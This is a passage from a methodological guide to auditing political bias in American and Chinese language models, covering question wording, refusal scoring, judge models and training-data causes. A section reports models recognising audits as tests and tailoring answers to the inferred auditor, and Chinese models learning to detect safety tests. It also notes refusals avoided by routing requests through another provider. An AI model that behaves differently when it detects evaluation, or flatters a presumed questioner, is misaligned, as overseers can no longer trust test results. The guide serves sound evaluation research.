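Where zero falls also depends on the statements. One pair concerns whether China's claims in the South China Sea rest more on legitimate rights or on unlawful expansion. In 2016 an international tribunal found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over most of that sea, a ruling that China rejects. A model whose answers agree with the ruling will score on the American side, but an auditor who regards the ruling as settled law would not call that a lean.

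Moving the zero point would leave the 0.87 gap between the two groups unchanged, but it could change which groups appear to lean. If the truly neutral point on these seven topics were −0.31, halfway between the two averages, the American and Chinese models would lean towards their own countries by the same amount. Nobody knows where the neutral point is, so the gap is a safer finding than the claim that only one group is biased.

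### Loaded words and hidden assumptions

A reversed pair can't remove an assumption that both statements share. The two Taiwan statements judge an American commitment by its effect on stability, and neither mentions what people in Taiwan want. Individual words can carry assumptions as well. Here are two questions that an auditor might write about the same event:

- If China invades Taiwan, should other countries help to defend it?
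- If China reunifies with Taiwan by force, should other countries interfere?

Both questions use loaded terms. "Invades" suggests that Taiwan is a separate country, "reunifies" suggests that it belongs to China, and "interfere" makes outside help sound improper. Auditors usually notice the other side's loaded terms more easily than their own, and many Americans would see nothing wrong with the first question, just as many people in Beijing would accept the second. A more neutral version would describe what each side does: "If the People's Republic of China used armed force to take control of Taiwan, should the United States send troops to fight there?"

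*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a question's wording changes models' answers. Ten models answered matched pairs of questions on ten disputed topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. In one pair, the first question asked whether Britain should give military aid to "the Ukrainian government" after "Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the second replaced those terms with "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation". On average, changing the terms moved the answers by 0.74 points on a five-point scale. It reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs among the seven open-weight models and 4.2 percent among the three closed models.

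That difference could produce a false gap between countries. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the best-known American ones are closed. If an auditor compares the two groups using loaded questions, the Chinese models' answers may shift more because open-weight models are easier to sway. Three closed models are too few to be sure that closed models are harder to sway, and their results varied widely. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9 percent of multiple-choice pairs, but Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1 percent. An auditor can check for a false gap by asking every model both versions of each question and seeing whether the gap between countries changes with the wording.

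Averaging the answers to two versions of a question loaded in opposite directions doesn't reliably give the answer to a neutral version. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues took their neutral questions from national election surveys. Compared with those, wording that favoured one side of a topic, such as support for Ukraine, moved answers 0.74 points toward that side, while wording that favoured the other side moved them only 0.23 points in the opposite direction. These figures cover loaded assumptions as well as loaded terms. The average of the two would be about a quarter of a point away from the neutral result.

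Even questions meant to be neutral can make a model's answers lean politically. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) compared two ways of writing questions. The first inserted topics into templates such as "What is your opinion on [X]?" For the second, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote complete questions modelled on ones that real users had typed. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini was on average 0.48 points from the middle of a scale from −2 to +2 with the neutral templates, and 0.07 points away with Claude's neutral questions.

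Most of the difference came from climate change and the war in Ukraine. The templates called the war "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine", which the model seemed to treat as a hint that Russia was in the wrong. When asked for its opinion, the model leaned towards Ukraine by 1.16 points with the templates and 0.26 with the other questions.

"Invasion" is accurate, because Russian troops crossed Ukraine's border in force. Replacing it with "special military operation" would not make the question neutral, since that is Moscow's name for the war. An auditor can keep accurate words and drop those that pass judgement, such as "unprovoked" or "regime". If an accurate word still affects the answers, the auditor should report by how much.

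A loaded question can also hide a difference. *Echoes of Power* (Pacheco, Cavalini and Comarela, 2025) put 50 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT and DeepSeek, including whether a "Chinese virus" had caused the 2020 pandemic. The models had predicted that the American and Chinese positions on this question would differ strongly, but their own answers were compatible. Their answers about the pandemic may be compatible however the question is worded, or the insulting phrase may have prompted both models to correct it before saying anything on which they might differ. An auditor could check by asking the question again without the phrase.

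### Forced choices and realistic tasks

Forced-choice questions produce answers that are easy to score and to compare between languages, and they make the reversed-pair calculation possible. But people rarely ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree". They ask it to explain a dispute or draft a speech, and bias can then appear in what the model leaves out or the name it uses for a place. Ozerov found that some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, inserted terms implying that Taiwan is part of China while doing routine tasks, which agree-or-disagree questions would not have caught.

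Realistic tasks can end up measuring obedience rather than political bias. When users asked for a text arguing one side, Chalkidis found that GPT 5.4 mini mostly wrote what they wanted. On climate change, it scored −1.98 for texts urging action and +1.00 for texts playing the problem down. When users with the same two views only asked for information, the scores were −0.78 and −0.02. Audits built on writing requests, such as Lim and Röttger's, therefore need to separate requests that take a side from those that don't.

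Multiple-choice and written questions often produce different results. For the open-weight models tested by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, answers to matching questions in the two formats fell on the same side of the scale only about 71 percent of the time. Loaded terms usually had more effect on multiple-choice answers, while loaded assumptions, as in "How does immigration depress wages?", usually had more effect on written ones. That makes sense because a model can choose "disagree" when a form presents a false statement, but a "how" question prompts it to explain a claim it might otherwise have disputed.

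Changing the answer format can reverse how models rank on bias. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a small Mistral model showed the most bias of those tested when it had to pick an option (16.4 percent on one measure) and the least when it could write freely (1.4 percent). Much of the drop came from refusals, and the judge model sometimes recorded a real answer as "unknown", so the lower figure is weak evidence that the model was less biased.

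Researchers disagree on how forced choices distort the results. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews the conflicting studies. In one, the models' survey answers looked nearly random after the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. In another, cultural differences were stronger when the models could answer freely, and a third found fairly consistent results across the two formats. An auditor who uses only one format can't tell how much of a lean comes from the format. If a Chinese model leans towards Beijing in both reversed pairs and ordinary explanations, the finding is much harder to dismiss.

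### Models that notice the test

Models can recognise a multiple-choice question about politics as a test. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models, five American and one Chinese, to describe who was probably asking the questions. In 94 percent of the replies, the models named a researcher, a pollster or an academic, often because of the format.

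The models also adapted their answers to the person asking. On 500 questions that divide Americans by party, they answered more like Democrats than Republicans 70 to 77 percent of the time. That share fell to between 14 and 43 percent when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to between 85 and 93 percent when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models treat the questioner as left-leaning by default. When asked which answer an unidentified user wanted, the models chose the one typical of Democrats 75 percent of the time. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model's account of its reasoning may not describe what produced its answer.

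Models may tailor their answers to the user's apparent country, which could affect a comparison between countries. Ozerov told models that they were working inside a company in a particular country. Some gave answers more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. An auditor who writes in American English may therefore receive answers suited to an American, even without mentioning a country. Asking the same questions on behalf of users in several countries would show how much the user's country changes the answers.

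Realistic questions are harder to recognise as a test. Chalkidis asked people to rank questions by how likely a real user was to have typed them. They ranked questions written by Claude almost as high as real ones, and templated questions last. Language models distinguished the templated questions from the others more clearly than people did, but Chalkidis didn't test whether recognising a template changes a model's answer. Claude's questions could also bring in American assumptions, so an auditor comparing American and Chinese models would benefit from having a Chinese model write half of them.

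Models from different countries may also differ in how often they notice that they are being tested. Neo Research, a lab that studies this, scored Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus at nearly 80 percent for test awareness, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 at 39 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 17 percent, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models' scores had risen from near zero within a few months.

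Those figures come from safety tests, but if political tests produce a similar gap, identical questions would give the American model more chances to behave better than it normally would. When Ozerov forced models to answer yes or no, they were much more likely to reason about which answer was expected, and the results sometimes changed substantially. Where a model's reasoning is visible, an auditor can exclude answers whose reasoning mentions a test and check whether the difference between the countries' models stays the same.

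## Scoring the answers

The auditor has to turn thousands of answers into numbers. Multiple-choice answers need little more than arithmetic, though someone still has to decide how to score refusals. A person or machine has to judge the written answers, and the judge's own political bias can affect the score.

### What a refusal is worth

An auditor can count a refusal as neutral, count it as bias or leave it out. ByteDance's Seed, one of the five Chinese models that Guey and colleagues tested, shows how much the choice matters. It took no side on 57.7 percent of items and averaged −1.70 on the rest, close to the pro-China end of the scale. Since an abstention counts as zero, Seed's overall lean was

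0.577 × 0 + 0.423 × (−1.70) = −0.72

Seed's score made it the fourth most pro-China of the 11 models. Without the abstentions, it would rank first, ahead of DeepSeek. If an auditor counted silence about Xinjiang as mildly favourable to Beijing and scored it −1, Seed's score would be −1.30.

Leaving out the abstentions also makes Seed's −1.70 largely a Mandarin score, while DeepSeek's −1.19 covers both languages about equally. Seed's averages in each language imply that it abstained at least 84 percent of the time in English, and that more than 80 percent of the items it answered were in Mandarin. In Mandarin alone, counting abstentions as zero, DeepSeek averaged −1.49 and Seed −1.38, so DeepSeek was again the more pro-China of the two.

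The results are clearer when the auditor reports the refusal rate and the lean of the remaining answers as two numbers for each language. The auditor can also report the range of possible scores. Counting every abstention as the strongest possible view in one direction or the other gives Seed a range of −1.87 to +0.43. The comparison between countries depends much less on how abstentions are scored. Excluding them moves the Chinese models' average from −0.75 to −0.97, and every Chinese model still scores below every American one.

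Waight and colleagues also had to decide how to treat refusals in *Model Audit*, an updated version of their test of commercial models. They ask each model a question in English and in Chinese, and a judge picks the answer that is more positive about the leader, country or institution. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5 percent of the prompts in at least one language, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8 percent. Under the original rules, refusals went to the judge, who usually picked the real answer in the other language, but the new version drops those prompts.

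The way refusals are scored can reverse a finding. In an invented example, a model gets 100 questions and refuses 20 of them in Chinese only. Among the other 80, the Chinese answer is the more positive one 48 times. The Chinese answer is therefore more positive in 60 percent of comparisons if the refusals are excluded, but in only 48 percent if they are counted as less positive answers.

Dropping refusals can also hide a bias. When a question concerned a leader outside China, the models often justified their refusals by citing a policy of non-interference. A model that praises Xi Jinping but won't discuss other leaders is treating them differently, and the new rule removes the evidence by excluding those refusals. Waight and colleagues let anyone rerun the analysis with the refusals included.

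Lim and Röttger put refusals in a separate category. The four models they tested refused less than 6 percent of requests overall, but the refusals clustered on a few subjects. On Chinese surveillance abroad, the Chinese models refused about 21 percent of requests and the American models 1.5 percent. On Donald Trump's outreach to China before his second term, the American models refused 15 percent and the Chinese models 10 percent.

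Swapping the countries helps show when a refusal is bias. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open-weight models descriptions of invented war crimes and other violations of international law, then swapped the aggressor and the victim. It counted a refusal as unequal treatment only if the model refused one version and not the other. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B both refused outright a little over a fifth of the time, but GPT-OSS-120B refused exactly one version in 3.8 percent of pairs, compared with 18 percent for Qwen. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on this test, which is another reason to publish the refusal rate.

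### Human raters

People from different countries can read the same text differently. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), raters from five countries decided whether the same English posts were hateful. The majority verdicts from all five countries matched on only 56.2 percent of the posts. Australian and British verdicts matched most often, on 83.7 percent, and Singaporean and South African verdicts least often, on 74 percent. Raters in Beijing and Washington might well differ more over a text about Taiwan, but hate speech is too different a subject for us to estimate how much more from this study.

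Auditors usually report how well their raters agree, often as kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Politics can still affect the ratings when kappa is high. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), Democrats, Republicans and independents labelled social media comments about Covid-19 vaccines. Their party affected how they classified a comment's subject, but had no detectable effect on their labels for vaccination and regret. Yet kappa was higher for subject (0.51) than for vaccination (0.43) or regret (0.45). Auditors can better check for political influence by comparing the average ratings of each national or political group.

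Rating instructions can introduce political bias even when the raters have none. *HQP* (2023), a collection of tweets for training propaganda detectors, told its raters to count tweets "designed to spread pro-China stance" on the Uyghur conflict as propaganda. The background reading included articles from the *New York Times* and Lawfare. These instructions may suit a project for catching Chinese influence campaigns. But in an audit of bias, an American and a Chinese rater who both followed this rule would agree because they had the same instructions, so their agreement would not show that the ratings were unbiased.

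Lim and Röttger also gave their raters detailed rules and asked them to set aside their own views. Two people labelled each text, and a third settled disagreements. The raters agreed about equally well in English and Chinese (0.77 and 0.76 on a measure similar to kappa). They were all students from Singapore and mainland China, so their agreement can't show whether Americans would have labelled the same texts neutral or critical.

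Raters shouldn't know which model wrote an answer. Removing the model's name may not be enough, because style can also identify the model. In Lim and Röttger's data, Qwen-3's texts were on average two-thirds longer than GPT-4o-mini's. An auditor can ask raters to guess which country each text's model comes from. If they do better than chance, the blinding has failed, and the auditor can compare the scores given with correct guesses to those given with incorrect ones.

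### When auditor and judge share a side

Human raters are slow and expensive, so most large audits use a judge model. *Analysis of LLM Bias* compares DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Researchers at Taiwan AI Labs in Taipei and a co-author at Taiwan's National Defense University took 1,200 news stories from a platform that tracks online trolls and had a model turn each into a general question without names, places or dates. They put the questions to both models in English, Simplified Chinese (used on the mainland) and Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan), which produced 7,200 answers.

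OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored every answer from 0 to 3 on each of five signs of Chinese state propaganda, such as slogans and the handling of dissent. An answer with at least one point on any sign was labeled "propaganda". GPT-4o scored negative treatment of the United States separately, again with one point as the threshold. The table shows the percentage of answers with each label.

| Language | Propaganda, DeepSeek-R1 | Propaganda, o3-mini-high | Anti-US, DeepSeek-R1 | Anti-US, o3-mini-high |
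|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 6.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Traditional Chinese | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0 |
| English | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

Taiwan is a party to the dispute with Beijing, and the judge, GPT-4o, was made by OpenAI, which also built one of the two models tested. OpenAI's o3-mini had also written and translated the questions. None of this makes the results wrong. GPT-4o found Chinese propaganda in nearly 5 percent of the OpenAI model's Simplified Chinese answers, which doesn't look like simple favouritism. Favouring one developer over the other also can't explain why DeepSeek's rates fell so sharply from Simplified Chinese to English.

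The human check was too small to be conclusive. One person reviewed 60 answers from each model for propaganda. The paper describes these as 30 that GPT-4o had flagged and 30 that it hadn't, but the accuracy figures fit 15 flagged and 45 unflagged. If so, the reviewer rejected three of the 15 flags for DeepSeek and two of the 15 for o3-mini-high. If the same share of flags were wrong in Simplified Chinese, the number of flagged answers would fall from 82 to about 66 for DeepSeek and from 58 to about 50 for o3-mini-high, and the gap between the models would shrink by about a third.

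The anti-US gap is much larger, at 60 answers to none in Simplified Chinese. But the human reviewer checked only 30 of o3-mini-high's 3,600 answers for this label and found nothing, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10 percent. An easy way to test both results would be to have a Chinese judge and a rater from outside Taiwan score the same answers.

### Checking judges and mixing them

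Lim and Röttger chose their judge by testing six candidates on 500 texts, half in each language, that their raters had already labelled. The table gives each candidate's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

| Judge | Country | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | United States | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Grok 3 mini | United States | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 235B | China | 0.71 | 0.76 |
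| Ernie 4.5 | China | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | France | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | France | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Both Chinese judges were more accurate in Chinese and the other four were more accurate in English, although the margins of error are wide. An auditor who validated a judge only in English could therefore overestimate its accuracy in Chinese. Lim and Röttger chose Gemini, which was the most accurate overall. But when they merged the labels into positive, neutral and negative, Qwen3 was about as accurate as Gemini overall and slightly more accurate in Chinese.

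A judge's accuracy doesn't show which side its errors favour. Two judges could both be right 80 percent of the time, with one erring in China's favour and the other against it. The auditor can detect this with the same human labels by counting the errors in each direction, separately for texts about China and texts about the United States.

Guey and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as their judge, even though it was the most pro-American of the models they tested. It had little to judge, because 92 percent of the answers were one of the four fixed options. A Chinese model acting as a second judge gave the same score to 97.9 percent of the 1,505 written answers. A person also labelled 150 answers, including many on which the judges disagreed, and took the opposite side from GPT-4o-mini in 4.7 percent of them and from the Chinese model in 1.3 percent.

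Judges can disagree on the size of a bias and still agree on how models compare. Abboud and colleagues scored their pairs with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and again with GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, on a scale from 0 (identical treatment of the two countries) to 15. GLM's bias scores were 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than Claude's for every model, but the two judges ranked the models in almost the same order, and their scores led to the same conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons.

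Neither judge's score means much without a baseline. When Abboud and colleagues reworded the opening line of a prompt but kept the countries in place, Claude still rated the difference between the two answers at 2.5 points. Swapping the countries raised that to 3.8. About two-thirds of the apparent bias was therefore ordinary variation between two long texts.

*Model Audit* uses a panel of six judges and averages their verdicts. This improves on the original study, in which GPT-4o judged OpenAI's models and Claude judged Anthropic's. But five of the six judges are American, and the sixth, DeepSeek V3.2, is Chinese. If the American judges each favoured the Chinese-language answer 70 percent of the time and DeepSeek did so 40 percent of the time, the average would be 65 percent, and readers would not see that the judges had split by country.

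Adding more Chinese models as judges may not add a Chinese point of view, because the Chinese models tested in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* leaned American. Telling a judge to act Chinese isn't a good substitute either. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) asked models which country's account of a historical event was right and told them to answer as a Chinese patriot. The models favoured China in almost every comparison. This shows how well they follow instructions, but a patriot who always sides with the government is a caricature of a Chinese reader.

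### Whether judges favour a nationality

A judge may score a text differently depending on who supposedly wrote it. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 topics, from healthcare to the war in Ukraine. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and one from Mistral. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. In one condition the prompt named no author. In others it attributed the statement to a person, to someone from China, France or the United States, or to an AI model.

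When no author was named, the models' agreement with one another's statements was mostly 90 percent or higher. Attributing the same statements to "a person from China" lowered all four models' agreement ratings. Those of DeepSeek, the Chinese model, fell the most, by 6.2 points overall and 24.4 points on politics and international relations. On those subjects, Grok's ratings fell by 14.2 points and o3-mini's by 2.6, while Mistral's drop of 4.5 could have been due to chance.

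The models' explanations suggest that the low scores reflect a mismatch between the statement and the author's nationality, rather than hostility to Chinese people. DeepSeek rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85 percent when it came from "a person" and at zero when it came from a person from China, on the grounds that a Chinese author should support the One-China principle. Grok similarly rated a statement in favour of universal public healthcare at 95 percent, but at zero when the author was from the United States, saying that the proposal didn't fit the American system.

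Germani and Spitale conclude that the models treat agreement with one's government as the norm and give people lower scores when they depart from it. The results fit this conclusion. They found no visible bias against statements attributed to Chinese people on the environment, and DeepSeek's agreement scores on the war in Gaza were slightly higher for statements attributed to Chinese people and slightly lower for those attributed to Americans. However, the models' own explanations are weak evidence for the conclusion.

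The ratings measured agreement, but an audit's judge usually has to decide whether a text is slanted. Labelling the text with its author's country might affect that decision less, or in a different direction. If a judge associates Chinese authors with the party line, labelling an answer as DeepSeek's might make the judge more likely to flag the party line as slanted, or less likely to because it is treated as normal.

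Abboud and colleagues came closer to testing an audit's judge. They had Claude score some of their pairs a second time with the countries' names hidden. This lowered the average amount of bias it found by only 0.25 points out of 15 and didn't change the ranking of the models. But among the pairs where Claude judged that either China or the United States had received better treatment, China came out ahead in 21 percent with the names visible and 46 percent with them hidden.

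China's share also rose in the other three pairings that included it:

| China compared with | Names visible | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 21% | 46% |
| Philippines | 26% | 38% |
| India | 29% | 43% |
| Taiwan | 70% | 87% |

So an auditor who relied on Claude with the names visible would have reported that the tested models clearly favoured the United States over China, while one who hid the names would have reported almost no preference. But each percentage rests on only 23 to 33 pairs. Abboud and colleagues add that hiding the names removes relevant knowledge as well as prejudice, and their experiment can't separate the two. GLM couldn't serve as a Chinese comparison because, with the names hidden, it tended to favour one of the placeholder labels whatever the text.

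In a statement from the University of Zurich, Spitale calls language models "useful assistants, but never judges". This warning is a good reason not to let a single model decide the final scores. But ruling out models as judges entirely is too strict for an audit with thousands of answers, and human raters have national views of their own.

### A scoring procedure

An auditor can make it much harder for the scorer's politics to decide the result by taking five steps.

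1. Hide the origin of each answer, and the countries' names where the question allows it. Replacing the names isn't enough. When Abboud and colleagues did only that, GLM still identified both countries in about 45 percent of the pairs from their conflicts and disputes. After they also replaced capitals, leaders and characteristic places, it identified about 10 percent. Some questions make no sense with the names removed, such as whether Taiwan is a country. For these the auditor can at least hide the model's identity. Another option, which a press release on idw, a German science news service, recommends to users of AI judges, is to run the scoring with and without the source and see whether the result changes.

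2. Randomise the order of the answers, or better, have the judge score each pair in both orders. Claude gave the same total both times for only 44 percent of pairs in *Poli-Bias*, and the two totals differed by 0.83 points on average.

3. Translate both ways when comparing answers across languages. Waight and colleagues translate the Chinese answers into English and the English ones into Chinese, so that the judge can compare each pair within one language. If only the Chinese answers went through translation, clumsy phrasing could count against them. A bilingual rater should also check a sample, since machine translation can turn a party slogan into a bland phrase or make an ordinary expression sound like propaganda.

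4. Use judges from several countries, including at least one with no stake in the dispute, and give each country equal weight however many of its models are on the panel. People should then review the answers on which the judges disagree. In *Poli-Bias*, two human raters who worked without seeing the judges' scores still agreed fairly well on the pairs that had divided Claude and GLM most (0.67 on a version of kappa), while Claude's agreement with them was only 0.24.

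5. Publish the results for each judge separately, along with the instructions that the judges received. If Chinese models look more biased than American ones to every judge, the nationality of any one judge can't explain the gap. If they look more biased only to the American judges, the auditor may have measured the judges instead of the models.

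## Comparing languages and tracing the cause

Scoring a model's answers shows how far it leans, but not why. Asking the same questions in other languages and settings shows how widely the lean holds, and the pattern of differences gives clues about the cause. CAISI, for example, found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points far more often in Chinese than in English.

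### Three possible causes

A lean can come from the training data, from the developer's tuning in post-training or from a filter that the company runs on its service. An auditor can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time:

| What changes | What stays the same | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Model and question | Training data in that language, or tuning aimed at its speakers |
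| The maker's service or a downloaded copy | Model, question and language | A filter in the product |
| Before or after post-training | Model family and question | Tuning |
| Country named in the request | Model, task and language | A rule or habit specific to that country |
| Stated place of use | Model, question and language | Adaptation to the presumed user |

Filters are the easiest cause to isolate. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) asked 20 models about company annual reports. On Moonshot's own service, Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions as "high risk". Kimi answered all 20 when Spörer sent the same requests through another company's service, so the refusals came from Moonshot's service. Eight of the refused questions concerned Kweichow Moutai, a Chinese state-owned company whose report quotes a speech by Xi. Six concerned Nintendo, whose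 report contains nothing politically sensitive.

Using another company's service doesn't always avoid the filter. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Qwen3 Max returned error codes for sensitive prompts even through an outside service, which suggests that something blocked the prompts before they reached the model. Running a downloaded copy removes this uncertainty. CEIAS describes a study, R1dacted, that found censorship in DeepSeek-R1 even when researchers ran it locally, so a product filter can't fully explain that model's behaviour.

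Tuning and training data are harder to separate because both change the model itself. It helps to check whether the model has learned the facts it won't give. According to *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), Zhipu's GLM-Z1 gave detailed, accurate answers in English to all 32 questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. In Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong, although it recognised the subjects in both languages. Tuning is the likelier cause, because a shortage of frank Chinese text might explain a vague answer but doesn't easily explain a refusal from a model that gives the facts in English.

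A refusal can also come from ignorance. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused questions about political figures very often in Russian, while Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese. But some replies counted as refusals only said the model didn't know the person. An auditor should rule out ignorance as carefully for YandexGPT's Russian answers as for Claude's Chinese ones.

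Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, varied the setting instead of the language. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in China, the United States and an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They also refused more often when a request involved organising people, even in support of the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors targeted collective action more than criticism.

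This fits deliberate control but doesn't prove it. The Oversight Board found that some American models, which Chinese regulators don't supervise, also refuse more often when the target is the Chinese government. Liu and colleagues say they can't tell which stage of development produced the effect, or whether the law caused it. Their comparison between countries was also inconclusive. The difference in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18 points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones, but it disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

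### Reading intent into a lean

An auditor can't tell a developer's intentions from a model's answers alone, and so may assume that a foreign model's lean is deliberate and a domestic model's is accidental. Two American news stories show this contrast. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* describes Alibaba's Qwen as "programmed for censorship". Osmonbekov writes that American models that gave Beijing-friendly answers "may not be entirely immune" from Beijing's censorship. The stories present the Chinese developer as a culprit and the American ones as victims. Both descriptions could be right, but each needs evidence beyond the answers.

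The same evidence should support the same conclusion in both countries. Bladon and Bent found that Qwen shifted in China's favour during post-training, while American models shifted against China. An auditor who reads Qwen's shift as a sign of intent must read the American shift the same way, or accept that both could be side effects of choices made for other reasons. China's rules for AI companies give developers a motive, but an auditor would still need evidence linking the rules to the model's answers, such as a filter, company instructions or a change in the model after a new law.

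The cause also affects the remedy. Users can avoid a filter by running the model themselves, but they can't avoid slanted training data by switching to an American model that learned from the same web pages. The cause shouldn't change the answer's score, though, because a misleading answer misleads the reader equally either way.

### Chinese state media in training data

The most detailed evidence on training data comes from six linked studies that Waight and colleagues published in *Nature*. They use the term "state-coordinated media" rather than "propaganda" because people also use the latter to discredit media they oppose. Their Chinese material consisted of 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas.

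Researchers looked for text from state articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state article to suggest copying. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64 percent of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking official websites wouldn't remove most of them.

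Commercial developers rarely reveal their training data, so the researchers looked for traces of it in the models. They collected 1,000 phrases of 20 words each that were typical of the state articles, and gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each phrase. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The state text was therefore probably in their training data, but the test doesn't show that this text changed the models' judgements. The models could even have learned some phrases from articles that quoted the party to criticise it.

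To test whether such text can change a model's answers, the researchers further pretrained copies of Llama 2, whose original training data contained very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted articles, another on unscripted articles in state-controlled media on similar subjects, and a third on general Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the first copy gave a more favourable answer about China than the original model in almost 80 percent of comparisons in Chinese. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese.

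Training Llama on general web pages also made its answers more favourable to the Chinese government, though less so than training it on the scripted articles. Chinese and English answers might therefore differ somewhat even without government scripts. The experiment also differs from normal training, because the articles came last and models tend to retain recent text best. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles would be scattered through a vast amount of other text.

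### The language gap in commercial models

If state media affects commercial models in this way, the models should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. Nine research assistants compared the translated pairs without knowing which language each answer was originally in. They chose the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose it 52.8 percent of the time, about what chance would produce.

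A judge model then compared answers from four commercial models. The Chinese-language answer was more favourable to China in 68.8 percent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese. The result for China held when the researchers used real users' questions from ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites.

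The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their main language, which makes it easier to connect a language to one country's media. In countries with less press freedom, the models' answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than their English answers. In the countries with the freest press, they were about as favourable as the English answers or more critical. The pattern remained when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese for comparison instead of English.

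This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. Some of their languages have little text online, for example, so any single source could have more influence. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state media control best explains all six together. This explanation is plausible, especially for China, where they found the text in training data and showed that it can change a model. For the other countries, they have only the language comparison.

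### A small gap can hide a strong lean

The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024. *Model Audit*, a 2026 update, repeated the Chinese-English comparison on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3. All nine still described Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* found the same relationship with press freedom, although it excluded refusals, which made up 33.6 percent of DeepSeek V4 Pro's responses and 2.5 percent of GPT-5.5's.

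DeepSeek V4 Pro's language gap was small. Its Chinese answer was the more favourable one in only 59 percent of comparisons about China, where 50 percent would mean no gap. But the model already leaned strongly towards China in English, which an auditor could miss by looking only at the gap. It called the country's courts and laws "fundamentally fair and just" and used the party's own term for the political system, "whole-process people's democracy".

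*Cross-Model Audit* avoids this mistake by also comparing different models in the same language. It uses a Bradley-Terry model, a method that can rank chess players from the results of their games. Each combination of model and language counts as a player and receives a strength s. The chance that the judges find player i's answer more favourable than player j's is

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

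In an invented example, model A has a strength of 1 in English and 4 in Chinese, and model B has 40 in English and 58 in Chinese. A's Chinese answers beat its English ones 80 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for B. A has the larger language gap, but B's English answers would beat A's Chinese ones 91 percent of the time.

In the real comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as the most pro-China model in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model. The judges were one American model and one Chinese model, so this result doesn't depend on American judges alone. But the ranking is relative, so it can't show whether the average model is neutral about China.

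### Differences by country of origin

Pan and Xu found that all the models they tested refused more often in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if Chinese training text played a part. But this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models. If a shortage of uncensored Chinese text were the whole explanation, switching to English should have removed more of that gap.

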